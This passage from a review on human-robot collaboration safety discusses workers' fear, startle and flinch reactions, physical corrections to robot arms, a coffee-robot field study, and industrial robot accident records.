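People can fear a robot that is very unlikely to hurt them, as did the patient who gave up on an exoskeleton after two sessions. In *A vision-based closed-loop framework for adaptive ergonomic human-robot collaboration*, some participants remained uneasy when a robot with collision avoidance came closer or moved unexpectedly. A safe distance can also feel too close. In the earlier example, an arm 0.97 m away could stop before it reached the worker, but Arai and colleagues would keep it 2 m away to spare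 her mental strain. At 1.5 m, she might be tense even though the arm is well beyond the minimum safe distance.

The opposite failure, in which people feel at ease beside a dangerous robot, is harder to study ethically, so the evidence is indirect. Kulić cites an analysis of industrial accidents, most of which happened when the operator was unaware that the robot was moving. Those operators had no reason to fear the movement. A worker beside an arm with worn brakes likewise could not sense that its stopping distance had grown.

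Reassurance can also make people feel safer without changing the hazard. Rubagotti and colleagues report that people felt safer when they had learned about a robot's safety features. Those people would presumably feel just as safe if one of the features had since failed. Several of the quiz players said they were comfortable because the experimenter could come in if anything went wrong. The experimenter might offer some protection from a conversational humanoid, but a person in the next room could not stop a fast robot arm in time.

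Fear is therefore weak evidence of danger, and calm is even weaker evidence of safety. Using a personal ρ to set the robot's limits would violate the cautious policy, because a relaxed person's low ρ raises the safety score without changing the distance the robot needs to stop.

### Acting on fear when the robot is safe

Employers still have good reason to respond when workers fear a harmless robot, because prolonged stress is itself harmful. Rubagotti and colleagues point out that stress from constantly working with a robot that feels unsafe can damage a person's health, although the damage is harder to see than a collision injury. *Transforming neurophysiological data into measurable stress metric* describes how workers may become anxious from watching a cobot all day, keeping up with it and worrying that it will malfunction. Stress of this kind falls outside the definition of unsafe behaviour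 used here.

Slow signals are good enough to detect lasting tension. For example, a measurement that takes a minute can show that a worker has been tense since the robot arm's path changed on Monday. The robot's operators would have to rule out other causes, such as a hot workshop or a heavier batch of parts, and respect the legal limits on inferring workers' emotions. Asking the worker would often be quicker, and she could also say which movement bothers her.

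A remedy can be as simple as a tone before each arm movement or a button that lets the worker start it. Both still allow handovers, which would be impossible if every arm had to stay 2 m away. If a worker tenses up whenever the arm passes behind her, moving its path to where she can see it may help more than slowing it down, and would also make her less likely to back into the arm.

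## Flinches, sudden movements and pushes against the robot

Whole-body reactions, such as backing into a robot arm, put a worker at much greater risk of injury than a frown or a faster heartbeat does. A flinch may move her hand away from a gripper or into its path, and a push directly changes the arm's movement. Worn motion sensors can record the flinch, and the arm's joint sensors can record the push, even when no camera has a view of her face.

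### Startle and surprise

Kirschner and colleagues treat startle as a strong form of surprise. In their scheme for coding video, a surprised person raises their eyebrows, widens their eyes and drops their jaw. A startled person blinks rapidly, lowers their eyebrows, tightens their neck or jerks their shoulders, and may smile with relief a moment later. People in either state may duck, lean away or freeze.

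A wearable robot can startle someone just by moving their limbs. In *Evidence for Startle Effects due to Externally Induced Lower Limb Movements*, Castellote, Kofler and colleagues (2017) suspended 11 healthy people in an exoskeleton that bent the left knee at three intensities, but occasionally bent the right knee fast instead. Most fast movements produced a startle response, which came sooner and was larger for the right knee, presumably because participants expected that movement less.

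Participants also had to extend their right wrist when they felt the knee move, and the wrist muscle responded soonest after the fast movements. Researchers call this the StartReact effect, in which a startle speeds up a movement the person has already prepared. A worker who is startled just as she is about to reach towards a gripper might therefore reach sooner instead of pulling back.

A flinch can cause an injury even if the robot has stopped. Suppose a startled worker jerks her hand into a stationary arm at 2 m/s. With the formula and illustrative values used earlier for contact, the force would be about 400 N, well above the 150 N limit. Slowing a moving arm after she flinches would therefore not bring the force below the limit.

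People also flinch when they are neither afraid nor in danger. In *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, ten people took objects from a robot arm at five distances. Five of them flinched as the arm moved to the nearest position, and three as it moved to the second nearest. None showed signs of fear or discomfort, and all but one, who used a wheelchair, approached the arm again once it was in place. A monitor that treated every flinch as a sign of danger would have given several false alarms in this short trial.

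### When people flinch at an approaching arm

Kirschner and colleagues' Expectable Motion Unit is software designed to prevent flinches by limiting the arm's speed near people. To find suitable limits, they used the tablet-quiz experiment described earlier. The arm traced squares 44 cm from the tablet, then moved straight towards the participant and stopped between 0 and 25 cm from the tablet's edge. It approached at 0.25 m/s in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in the other, where the fastest approaches ended closest to the person. Participants then had hands-on training with the robot and repeated the procedure.

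Two coders watched the videos and noted every sign of startle or surprise that followed an arm movement. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For each combination of speed and distance, the researchers calculated the share of approaches that produced a reaction. They call the resulting table a risk matrix for involuntary motion.

The term "involuntary motion" is somewhat misleading, because raised eyebrows alone counted. A figure of 15 per cent may therefore include participants who did not move a hand. The matrix also does not show how far or in which direction people moved, and a designer would need both to work out how often a flinch would end in a collision.

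The researchers also left out each participant's first approach, which produced significantly more reactions than the later ones. The matrix therefore covers people who know that the arm will come towards them but not exactly when. It probably underestimates the reactions of a visitor or a new employee, who may not expect the arm to approach.

### A speed limit for avoiding flinches

From the matrix, Kirschner and colleagues derived a speed limit intended to keep the probability of a reaction at or below 15 per cent. It applies when the person is less than 30 cm away. The speeds they published fit a straight line:

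speed limit (m/s) = 0.03 + 1.5 × distance (m)

The arm may move at 0.33 m/s at 20 cm and at about 0.1 m/s at 5 cm. At these speeds, the arm would take about 1.8 seconds to cross the last 30 cm, compared with 1.2 seconds at a constant 0.25 m/s. The delay is small for an occasional handover but adds up if the arm approaches someone every few seconds.

An earlier method, the Safe Motion Unit, sets a second limit. It uses injury data to calculate how fast the arm can hit a given part of the body without harming it. The arm moves at the lowest of three speeds: the one its task calls for, the injury limit and the flinch limit. The flinch limit can therefore only slow the arm down, which fits the cautious policy. The software predicts people's reactions from those of earlier participants and does not respond to how the person in front of it reacts, so it needs no camera on that person's face.

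Kirschner and colleagues tested the limit on 11 people:

| Distance from the tablet's edge | Speed | Reactions, first coder | Reactions, second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.405 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 m/s | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% | 13% |
| 5 cm | 0.105 m/s | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% | 50% |

They conclude that the method worked at five of the six distances. By the first coder's count it worked at only four, because 19 per cent is above the limit. The two coders disagreed about one reaction at 5 cm, which implies about 20 approaches at that distance, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 per cent.

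The failure at 0 cm is more informative because the arm was moving at only 3 cm per second, yet a quarter to a half of the approaches still produced a reaction. The arm stopped about 4 cm from the participant's fingertips, so closeness alone may have surprised someone absorbed in a quiz. Slowing the arm further would probably help less than warning the person before it approaches.

The three speeds for distances of 10 cm or less were also slower than any in the first experiment, so the researchers had to extrapolate from faster movements. They caution that their results apply to one arm and one task, and that other robots and situations need their own experiments. They also suggest adapting the threshold to the person, lowering it for a sleepy user and raising it for somebody watching the arm closely. A designer could do this without changing the injury limit.

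### Detecting sudden movements with worn sensors

A robot can also respond to sudden movements as they happen. Polito's doctoral thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Effective and safe framework for human-robot interaction* (2026), describes a detector that uses a motion sensor worn near the wrist. A neural network classifies each half-second window of acceleration and rotation data as "standard" or "abrupt".

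To collect training data, Polito had 60 people move small balls between stations on a bench, one every three seconds, following green lights. Twice in each run of 30 movements, a red light flashed at a different station, and participants had to redirect their hand there immediately. A buzzer also sounded twice per run, and they had to raise their arm as fast as possible. The signals came at unpredictable times, half a second after a movement had begun.

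The abrupt movements were therefore deliberate responses to instructions, although the buzzer may occasionally have startled someone. No robot caused any of them. A real flinch may be smaller or have a different shape, and a person who freezes produces hardly any acceleration for the sensor to detect. Baddoura and Venture (2014) studied a more natural encounter in *Human motion characteristics in relation to feeling familiar or frightened*. They put motion sensors on people who met a small humanoid robot without warning, and compared their arm and head movements with how frightened they said they had felt.

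Polito's network classified 93.4 per cent of the test windows correctly. But about 98 per cent of those windows came from ordinary movements, so a network that never gave an alarm would have had a higher accuracy. The other results are more useful:

- The network detected 74.7 per cent of the abrupt windows.
- It gave a false alarm in 6.3 per cent of the ordinary windows, or about one every eight seconds.
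- Only 16.6 per cent of its alarms were correct.

The network can miss a quarter of the abrupt windows and still catch most abrupt movements, because each movement spans several windows and one alarm is enough to stop the robot. When Polito scored whole three-second movements, counting one alarm as a detection, the network detected nearly all the abrupt ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on abrupt and ordinary movements, was at least about 83 per cent. If it caught almost every abrupt movement, it could have raised false alarms on up to a third of the ordinary ones. The analysis also included recordings the network had trained on, so the network may do worse with a new worker.

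Polito argues that false alarms are acceptable in a safety system, but concedes that they would reduce efficiency if each one stopped the robot. Polito proposes retraining the network on the ordinary movements it misclassified, and letting the robot continue when the person is far enough away. The second measure would also prevent some of the unnecessary stops from false alarms that remain after retraining.

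In a live demonstration, one person made a deliberate sudden movement while assembling parts with a small robot arm. The system detected it about 0.3 seconds after the peak in acceleration, and the arm stopped about 0.1 seconds later. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel up to 10 cm in those 0.4 seconds. A hand moving at 2 m/s could cover 60 cm before the system detected the movement, so the stop would come too late to prevent a collision caused by the flinch. It could still keep the arm from moving further towards someone who has lost their balance.

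Polito warns that human and robot reactions could amplify each other. For example, a worker might flinch, causing the arm to stop suddenly, which could startle her again. Slowing the arm smoothly might avoid this, but it would lengthen the stopping distance.

### Kicks, screams and running away

People in danger may also do things they expect a robot to understand. In *Fight-or-Flight*, Mahadevan, Somanath and Sharlin (2018) asked five people with experience in interaction design how they would respond to robots that were about to hurt them. The robots were a Roomba vacuum cleaner, a self-driving car, a small NAO humanoid and Baxter, a large humanoid. The participants watched short videos of each robot, heard about dangerous situations and then sketched or acted out ways to communicate their concern.

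Participants proposed kicking the Roomba to make it stop, and one said they wouldn't feel bad about kicking it if it was endangering them. For the NAO, they suggested a tap. They firmly rejected touching the car and preferred to gesture, change their posture or hurry across the road. They wanted Baxter to respond to screams and panicked phrases. Their choices depended on the robot's size and appearance and on how fast it approached.

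Mahadevan and colleagues compare these ideas to the defensive behaviour of people and other mammals, which includes attack, flight and cries for help. They suggest that robots should recognise such behaviour as a backup for their own safety systems. Recognising it could let the robot correct its movement and carry on, whereas an emergency switch shuts the machine down.

If a robot's safety system is designed to avoid contact, it may treat a kicking foot as an obstacle and dodge it, missing a signal that should make the robot stop. Dodging is fine if it also takes the robot away from the person, but the software should still record that somebody tried to kick it.

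The study shows what five designers thought people would do, and Mahadevan and colleagues call it preliminary. They say that an experiment must first establish whether people behave this way around robots. People discussing danger around a table have time to choose a response, and the ideas the paper reports do not include freezing. A robot that relied on a kick or a scream to detect danger would fail to protect someone who froze.

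### Pushes as disturbances or corrections

A push against the robot is easier to measure than a gesture, because the arm's joints register the force and direction of the push. Most robots that allow contact use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a damped spring attached to its planned path. If the spring has a stiffness of 200 N/m, a steady push of 20 N moves the arm 10 cm. When the person lets go, the arm returns to its path.

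Yielding to a push protects the person during the push but does not change the robot's plan. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) gives the example of someone who grabs a friend's hand to stop the friend from spilling a drink. A robot in the friend's place would yield, then continue spilling the drink once released, because its controller treats the push as a disturbance.

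Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, instead treat a push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. Their software scores each possible path on several features, such as how short it is, how close it stays to the table and how upright it keeps the cup. It multiplies each score by a weight and chooses the path with the highest total. The person is assumed to know the right weights, which the robot has to infer from their pushes:

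1. The robot measures the force of the push.
2. The software bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping the start and end points fixed. The bent path is its estimate of what the person wants.
3. It calculates the features of both paths.
4. It raises the weight of each feature that scores higher on the bent path and lowers the weight of each that scores lower.
5. It plans a new path with the new weights.

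The update rule in the fourth step is:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of bent path − features of planned path)

The learning rate α determines how much one push can change the weights. The rule comes from maximising how far the bent path scores above the planned one, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. A smaller α means a larger penalty.

### A cup carried too high

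Suppose a robot carries a cup 60 cm above a table, and the person would like it at 30 cm, where it is less likely to break if dropped. The table feature is 1 minus the height in metres, so it starts at 0.4. Its weight is 0 because the robot was not programmed to stay near the table. For simplicity, suppose the penalty for leaving the original height is the square of the change in metres. The best height in metres is then 0.6 minus half the weight.

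The person pushes the arm down by 20 cm, which raises the table feature from 0.4 to 0.6. With α set to 1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.2, and the robot plans a new path at 50 cm. A second push, from 50 to 30 cm, raises the weight to 0.4 and lowers the path to 40 cm. Under impedance control alone, the arm would have returned to 60 cm after each push.

People rarely change just one thing when they push an arm with seven joints. Suppose the first push, meant to lower the cup, also tilts it, so the feature for keeping it upright falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The rule then lowers that feature's weight by 0.1, which teaches the robot to be less careful about spilling. This matters if the coffee is hot.

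Losey and colleagues' remedy is to update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. Here that is the table feature, which changed by 0.2, so the weight for keeping the cup upright stays the same. But if the push had tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the robot would have learned only from the unintended tilt.

### How well people could correct the robot

In the first of two user studies, ten people corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Each person worked with a robot that learned from pushes and one that used impedance control alone. With the learning robot, they pushed for less time and with less total force, and the arm followed the desired path more closely. They also rated it higher on most questions:

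| Rating, from 1 to 7 (higher is better) | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Responded to corrections in a way that was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The last row matters for safety because an arm that takes a new path after a push might startle the person who pushed it. The difference is not significant, but the learning robot was clearly no easier to anticipate, and one participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". It would therefore make sense to limit the arm's speed after a push until the person has seen where it is going.

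In the second study, 12 people compared the two versions of the update rule. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the version that changes one weight at a time gave a better final result. When only the height was wrong, this version protected the angle, which was already right, but did worse at correcting the height. In both tasks, it made fewer changes in the wrong direction. The total force people applied and the total time they spent pushing did not differ significantly between the two versions.

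These studies provide little evidence about pushes as a warning of danger. Losey and colleagues showed participants the desired path and asked them to correct the robot, so nearly every push was a deliberate response to a known error. In ordinary work, some pushes would be accidental, and the studies provide no estimate of how many. The task most relevant to personal safety, in which the arm came too close to the participant's body, was used only for practice.

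### Telling a correction from a bump

Suppose the worker turns round and knocks the arm down with her elbow. If the bump lowers it by 20 cm, the software in the cup example will respond as it did to the first deliberate push and plan a path at 50 cm. The arm may now pass close to the hand she is resting on the table. She has no reason to expect the change, because she did not mean to teach the robot anything.

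The opposite mistake, treating a deliberate push as a disturbance, can be worse. If the arm is pressing on her hand and she pushes it up, the controller will press down again as soon as she lets go. The collision reflexes described earlier, which make the arm go slack or back away, are meant for such cases. Polito reads the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 as requiring robots to distinguish voluntary from involuntary contact.

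One way to distinguish an accidental bump from a deliberate correction is by how the force changes over time. A bump is typically short and sharp, while a correction tends to build up and last longer. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) uses a neural network to classify contact as intentional or accidental. A separate statistical model predicts the forces that the robot's own task should produce, so the method also works when the task involves pressing on something. The software then chooses one of three basic behaviours for the robot.

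Another clue is whether the push makes sense as a correction. The method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) estimates how well any objective the robot knows can explain a push, and uses this "situational confidence" to decide how to learn from it. If someone pushes the arm sideways, away from a hot pan, and the software has features only for height and tilt, no combination of weights will explain the push well. The robot should then learn little from it, rather than wrongly conclude that the person cares about the height of the cup. This also filters out some bumps, but not an elbow that accidentally knocks the arm towards the table, because that looks like a sensible correction.

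Several pushes together can be easier to interpret than one. Losey and colleagues' rule treats each push as separate evidence, while *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) considers how successive pushes are connected. If a worker pushes the arm away from a laptop and then pulls it down because the first push raised it too far, the pull only makes sense as a response to the push. People can also correct a robot without touching it. The learner in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) accepts changes to the scene as well as pushes, so it could learn from a worker who moves the laptop out of the arm's way.

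The robot can yield to the force immediately, whatever the cause, and wait until the contact ends before deciding whether to change its objective. If the evidence is unclear, it can move slowly and ask the person, as Stiber and colleagues' robot did after a suspicious facial expression.

Some mistakes will remain, so what the software learns should not override the robot's safety limits. In one of Losey and colleagues' simulations, a clumsy user who wanted the cup lower also tended to pull the arm towards their own body. When the robot updated all the weights at once, it began to favour paths closer to the user, who had to make extra corrections to undo this. A fixed minimum distance and a fixed speed limit would have kept those paths within safe bounds however many times the user pulled.

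## Field deployments and accident records

Most of the reactions described so far came from volunteers in a laboratory, who had little else to look at and could not easily walk away. Stiber, Taylor and Huang, who built the laboratory system that reads faces and speech, have since worked with Khan to observe people in a public place. *Signal or 'Noise'* (February 2026) describes how people there reacted to a coffee-making robot's errors. Accident reports are a second kind of field evidence. They cover robots that injured people, which no experiment can stage, but they contain little about how anyone reacted.

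### A coffee robot in a university hallway

The robot arm stood at a table near a seating area for about three weeks, six hours a day. Customers ordered coffee or hot chocolate on a touch screen. The arm loaded a capsule and a cup into a coffee machine, pressed the button and delivered the drink on a turntable. The researchers put no barrier between the customers and the arm because they did not want to suggest that the robot was dangerous or likely to fail. They stayed away except to restock when no customers were there.

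In some orders, the software made the arm err on purpose. The arm left out the capsule or the cup, did not press the button, or failed to pick up the finished drink. It then corrected the mistake so that customers got what they had paid for. The arm also made unplanned errors, such as dropping a capsule on the floor, and did not correct those.

Forty-nine people took part in 39 interactions, which lasted 5.4 minutes on average. Twenty-five of the interactions contained a total of 43 errors, and participants reacted to 42 of them (97.67 per cent). These reactions would be much harder for a monitor to detect than they were for the coders, who reviewed recordings and looked for reactions to errors they had already identified. The coders' list of 19 behaviours also included smiling and talking, which people do even when nothing is wrong.

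Participants first reacted, on average, 18.81 seconds after the point at which coders judged that they could have recognised the error. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel 4.7 m before any software could begin to classify the reaction. The standard deviation was 36.56 seconds, nearly twice the average, so a few very late reactions probably account for much of the average delay, and the typical reaction was probably faster. Even so, a designer could not rely on someone waiting for a drink to react promptly.

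The table shows some of the behaviours that the coders recorded.

| Behaviour | After an error (share of 43 errors) | At other times (share of 39 interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

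Dividing the first column by the second does not give a likelihood ratio, because the columns count different things. The first gives the share of errors that drew a behaviour, and the initial reactions lasted about nine seconds on average. The second gives the share of whole interactions, each lasting minutes, in which the behaviour occurred at least once outside the errors. Smiling may therefore have been far more frequent per minute after an error than at other times. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the researchers would need equal units. They could, for example, cut the 211 minutes of recordings into about 1,270 ten-second windows and count smiles in the windows with and without an error.

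Grimacing and freezing look more useful because they occurred only after errors. However, they followed at most 15 of the 43 errors, so a monitor that relied on them would have missed at least 28. They may also occur when nothing has gone wrong, although none were seen in the 211 uneventful minutes. By a standard rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to one every 70 minutes, or about seven false alarms in an eight-hour shift, even if the software made no recognition errors.

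Errors that the robot did not correct gave participants more chances to react. After dropping the capsule, the arm still made the motion of inserting it into the machine, closed the lid and brewed plain hot water. Of the 22 errors without an immediate recovery, 14 drew further reactions, which usually became more explicit. One participant first said "Oh no" and later explained that the machine could not brew coffee without a capsule. This supports the earlier suggestion that people's reactions are suited to detecting problems that develop slowly, although no error in this study had a consequence worse than a cup of hot water.

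### Groups and returning customers

Thirteen of the interactions involved groups of two to seven people. Both groups and individuals reacted to nearly every error, and the one error without a reaction apparently happened in front of someone who was alone. However, group members described or explained 96 per cent of the errors they saw (22 of 23), while people on their own did so for only 15 per cent (3 of 20). A system that listens for complaints would therefore have had little evidence of errors when a customer was alone. A worker alone at a bench may be just as quiet, and has nobody else to press the stop button.

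Conversation also makes it harder to pick out useful remarks. Groups volunteered 2.81 informative sentences per minute about the robot or the task, compared with 0.20 from people alone. Irrelevant speech increased even more, from 0.10 to 4.18 sentences per minute, raising its share of all informative and irrelevant sentences from a third to about 60%.

The researchers suggest that a robot could give more weight to signals that several group members share than to a signal from one person. This would filter out a customer's grimace at a text message. But they observed that when one participant reacted, others often responded to that person, so three people may look worried when only one of them has reacted to the robot. What people say is better evidence, because the robot can check a remark that the arm has not pressed the button hard enough, however many people agree with it.

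Seven customers came back at least once. Five stopped filming the robot on later visits, and three paid less attention, walking off or looking at their phones while it worked. Three reacted when an error they had seen before did not happen again, for instance by saying "oh it worked this time" or giving a thumbs up. As in the laboratory, a monitor could misclassify these reactions as signs of another failure. With only seven returning customers, these figures are weak evidence of how someone who works beside a robot every day for a year would react.

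Phones were a problem even on first visits, because they can distract people and hide their faces from the camera. Somebody filmed the robot in 44 per cent of interactions, and somebody used a phone for something else in 38 per cent. In the laboratory experiments, by contrast, participants were there largely to watch the robot.

Some customers also mistook correct actions for errors, such as when the arm gripped cups tightly to avoid dropping them, pulled hard on the capsule dispenser, or took two cups at a time so that a full one would not be too hot to hold. The double cup is the most troubling example because it was a safety precaution. A robot that learned to avoid whatever made customers frown might start serving coffee in a single cup, which could burn someone's fingers.

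### Hands in the robot's workspace

The researchers analysed participants' reactions afterwards, so no expression or remark changed what the robot did. A separate scene monitor protected against collisions, using a webcam pointed at the arm's workspace and software to detect hands in the image. If a hand entered, the arm paused and a loudspeaker played an instruction to move the hand. The arm carried on once the hand was gone.

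The detector relied on the assumption that anyone entering the workspace would put a hand in first. That is reasonable for a customer reaching for a cup but less safe for one bending over the table to see what has gone wrong, and people leaned in after 47 per cent of errors. The detector also did not protect objects. One customer observed that the robot had "just bonked a camera", and another worried aloud that a cup would fall and spill water everywhere. The second customer was warning of a possible hazard before anything had happened, but a monitor trained only to detect errors might discard the remark as noise.

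Participants physically helped the robot after 44 per cent of errors, and in 69 per cent of interactions that contained more than one error. Some of this help caused new errors, because the robot could not recognise it. The errors themselves may have been harmless, but they brought people's hands within reach of a moving arm. The arm in this coffee-table setting was fairly light, and a hand detector was there to pause it, but the same helpful response can be fatal in a factory.

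### What people were doing when robots injured them

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths that involved robots. In 32 of them, the robot struck or crushed the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance of the robot. The records describe the work in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of the 17 the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

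Non-fatal accidents show a similar pattern. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, studied 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43 per cent and installation or preparation for 11 per cent. The remaining 46 per cent happened during operation, but typically while the operator was doing something unusual, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot.

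These figures make it harder to treat reactions to robot errors as warnings of danger. In many of the accidents, someone had noticed a problem and moved close to the robot to deal with it. A monitor that detected their frown at a jammed machine would have correctly identified the error, but the hazard began only later, when they approached the robot.

The type of injury affects whether a reaction could help afterwards. In Korea, 52 per cent of the accidents trapped or crushed a part of the body, and 36 per cent were collisions or impacts. Vorndamme and colleagues' distinction between impact and clamping suggests that rescue is more likely when someone is trapped, because the robot can still release them. But a powerful robot can crush a finger faster than the person can react. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), which examined 77 severe accidents in the United States, found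 that stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. It recommends collision avoidance that detects individual hands and feet.

Many injuries near robots do not come from the robot's behaviour. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,076 claims, 85 per cent of which involved at most seven days off work. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and a tenth from slips, trips and falls. The robot had no power in at least 19 per cent of the claims. In 165 claims, a person hit an object or piece of equipment rather than being hit by it. Some of those people may have been recoiling from a robot, but each claim contains only one to three sentences about what happened.

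Suresh and colleagues classified 76 per cent of the claims as collaborative applications in a shared workspace. The category covers tasks such as assembly, welding and material handling, and the claims go back to 2001, when few factories had cobots. Many of the machines were probably conventional robots that people loaded and unloaded by hand, so the figure does not measure how many of the injuries cobots caused.

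### Whether anyone could have reacted in time

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker in the United States entered a robotic cell to adjust a sensor. The worker then told the operator to restart the equipment, and watched three robots to confirm that the adjustment had worked. The robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third, the worker entered one robot's area. The robot came down, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, where a probe pierced the skull. This account, in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator.

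During the first two cycles, the robots did what their program required, so the worker was right to be calm. Suppose the monitor with the invented error rates from earlier had been running and had treated the two cycles as independent quiet windows. It would have lowered its estimate of the danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90,000 just before the worker stepped in. If its designer had allowed it to relax the robot's limits when people seemed calm, it would have relaxed them just before the worker needed their protection.

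Once the worker was inside, the robot's normal movement became unsafe even though the robot made no error. Any reaction to the descending arm, if there was time for one, would have come within moments of the blow. The account does not establish whether the operator saw the worker go in. A sensor that detected a person in the robot's area could have stopped the robot without relying on a human reaction.

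In the second case, in June 2016, an assembly line at the Ajin USA plant in Alabama stopped, and a 20-year-old worker entered a robotic station to clear a sensor fault. According to OSHA's statement in Claims Journal (2016), the robot "restarted abruptly" and crushed her. OSHA found that the company had no procedures to keep machinery from starting up during maintenance. Her reaction to the fault led her into the station, and once there she had no reason to show fear until the stationary robot moved.

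In 2015, a warehouse worker at a Washington water-bottling plant died in much the same way. A laser-guided forklift crushed the worker, who, according to Layne, was trying to remove debris from it when it reactivated. The Washington State FACE Program's *Automation/Robot Fatality Narrative* (2018) reports that torn strips of plastic wrapping often obstructed the sensors of these vehicles. When such faults are frequent, workers have to approach the machine more often. A reaction-based monitor would create the same problem if its false alarms halted a robot until somebody went in to reset it. Each false alarm would waste time and also send a person to the place where most of these victims died.

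In the third case, there was probably time for a rescue. According to CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, an experienced die-cast operator in Michigan entered the working area of a running robot at about 1 p.m. on 21 July 1984. The robot pinned him between its back end and a steel safety pole. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) reports that the robot then stalled and kept pressing on him until someone found him at about 1:15. The operator of the next machine could not see where he was pinned and came over because he heard a steady hiss from an air hose.

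The robot's cycle took about a minute, so he may have been trapped for most of that quarter of an hour. A detection delay of nine seconds is short by comparison. It is less clear what a monitor could have detected, because a man with a robot pressing on him may be unable to shout or move his arms, and a camera aimed at the front of the robot would not have shown his face. A contact sensor that made the arm release him would have been more dependable than interpreting his reaction.

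A death in Japan in 1981 is a strong argument for robots that respond to bystanders. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts how a maintenance worker climbed over a safety fence and accidentally activated the robot he was trying to fix. His colleagues saw the robot crush him but did not know how to stop it, although opening the fence would have cut the power. The robot had no means of using their reaction. A microphone and software that recognised screams might have stopped it sooner, but so might an obvious stop button and an hour's training.

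In other cases, the victim was not looking toward the hazard. Posch describes a 1979 death at a Ford plant in Michigan, where a transfer vehicle's arm crushed a man from behind as he climbed into a storage rack. Nobody found him for half an hour. NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, reports that in 1999 a machine operator in Nebraska tripped a light sensor with his foot, and a robotic platform came down on his head.

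Scene monitors can also fail if they measure the wrong thing. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a 2019 accident in which a worker troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door, and a robotic arm struck the worker and ruptured their intestines. An interlock normally stops a machine when the door opens, so it protects people only if nobody is inside when the door is closed.

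### Near misses that nobody records

These cases make human reactions look less useful than they probably are. An accident enters the records because somebody was hurt. If a worker sees a robot arm coming and pulls her hand away, or a colleague hits the stop button in time, there is usually no injury and therefore no report.

Suppose that robots in a group of factories move dangerously towards someone 1,000 times a year, and that people get out of the way or stop the robot 990 times. The records would contain ten injuries. A researcher who read all ten might conclude that people never react in time, when in fact they did so in 99 per cent of cases. (The numbers are invented, and the true proportion is unknown.)

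The more serious an accident is, the more likely it is to appear in accident records. Of the 20 most recent accidents in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot", up to February 2024, nine were fatal, although one of those deaths was from natural causes. Only one of the 1,076 Ohio compensation claims involved death benefits. Suresh and colleagues point out that even compensation claims miss injuries, because some workers fear retaliation or do not understand the system. Layne thinks a keyword search probably missed some of the deaths as well.

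The bias does not show that software could detect the reactions that prevented injuries. A worker who pulls her hand away in time has already protected herself, so a monitor would help only if it stopped the robot from repeating the movement. Employers would need to record near misses to find out how often this would happen. A robot could log the position and speed of its arm whenever someone suddenly withdrew a hand, and an engineer could later check which withdrawals had followed unsafe movements. The coffee robot's hand detector could have supplied part of such a log, but the study includes no count of how often it paused the arm.

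A log would also give a better estimate of the base rate. Ohio had about 54 robot-related claims a year. Suppose that 10,000 robots each worked near people for 2,000 hours a year, another invented figure. That would mean one claim for every 670 million two-second windows. Even with 1,000 dangerous moments for every claim, only one window in 670,000 would be unsafe, compared with the 1 in 1,000 assumed in the earlier example. With a likelihood ratio of 18, only about one alarm in 37,000 would be correct, so almost any response more disruptive than a brief slowdown would be hard to justify.

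### Consent and bystanders

Collecting such data, or running any camera-based monitor, means observing people who may not want it. In the coffee study, tape on the floor marked the recording area, and signs there and on the doors to the hallway explained that crossing it meant agreeing to be recorded. Customers then gave explicit consent on the touch screen, and the researchers kept recordings only if participants had also completed a written consent form. The camera that detected new arrivals stored no video. The researchers also left out the speech of passers-by, with whom participants talked in 15 per cent of interactions.

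This works for a study, where the researchers can discard a recording. A safety monitor has to protect people who have not consented, including a child who runs across the tape. It could process images immediately and keep none of them, which is enough to detect a hand or a sudden movement. But the laboratory experiments suggest that software interprets a person's facial expressions better after training on that person, which requires stored recordings. A robot in a hallway would not have these for most of the people it encountered.

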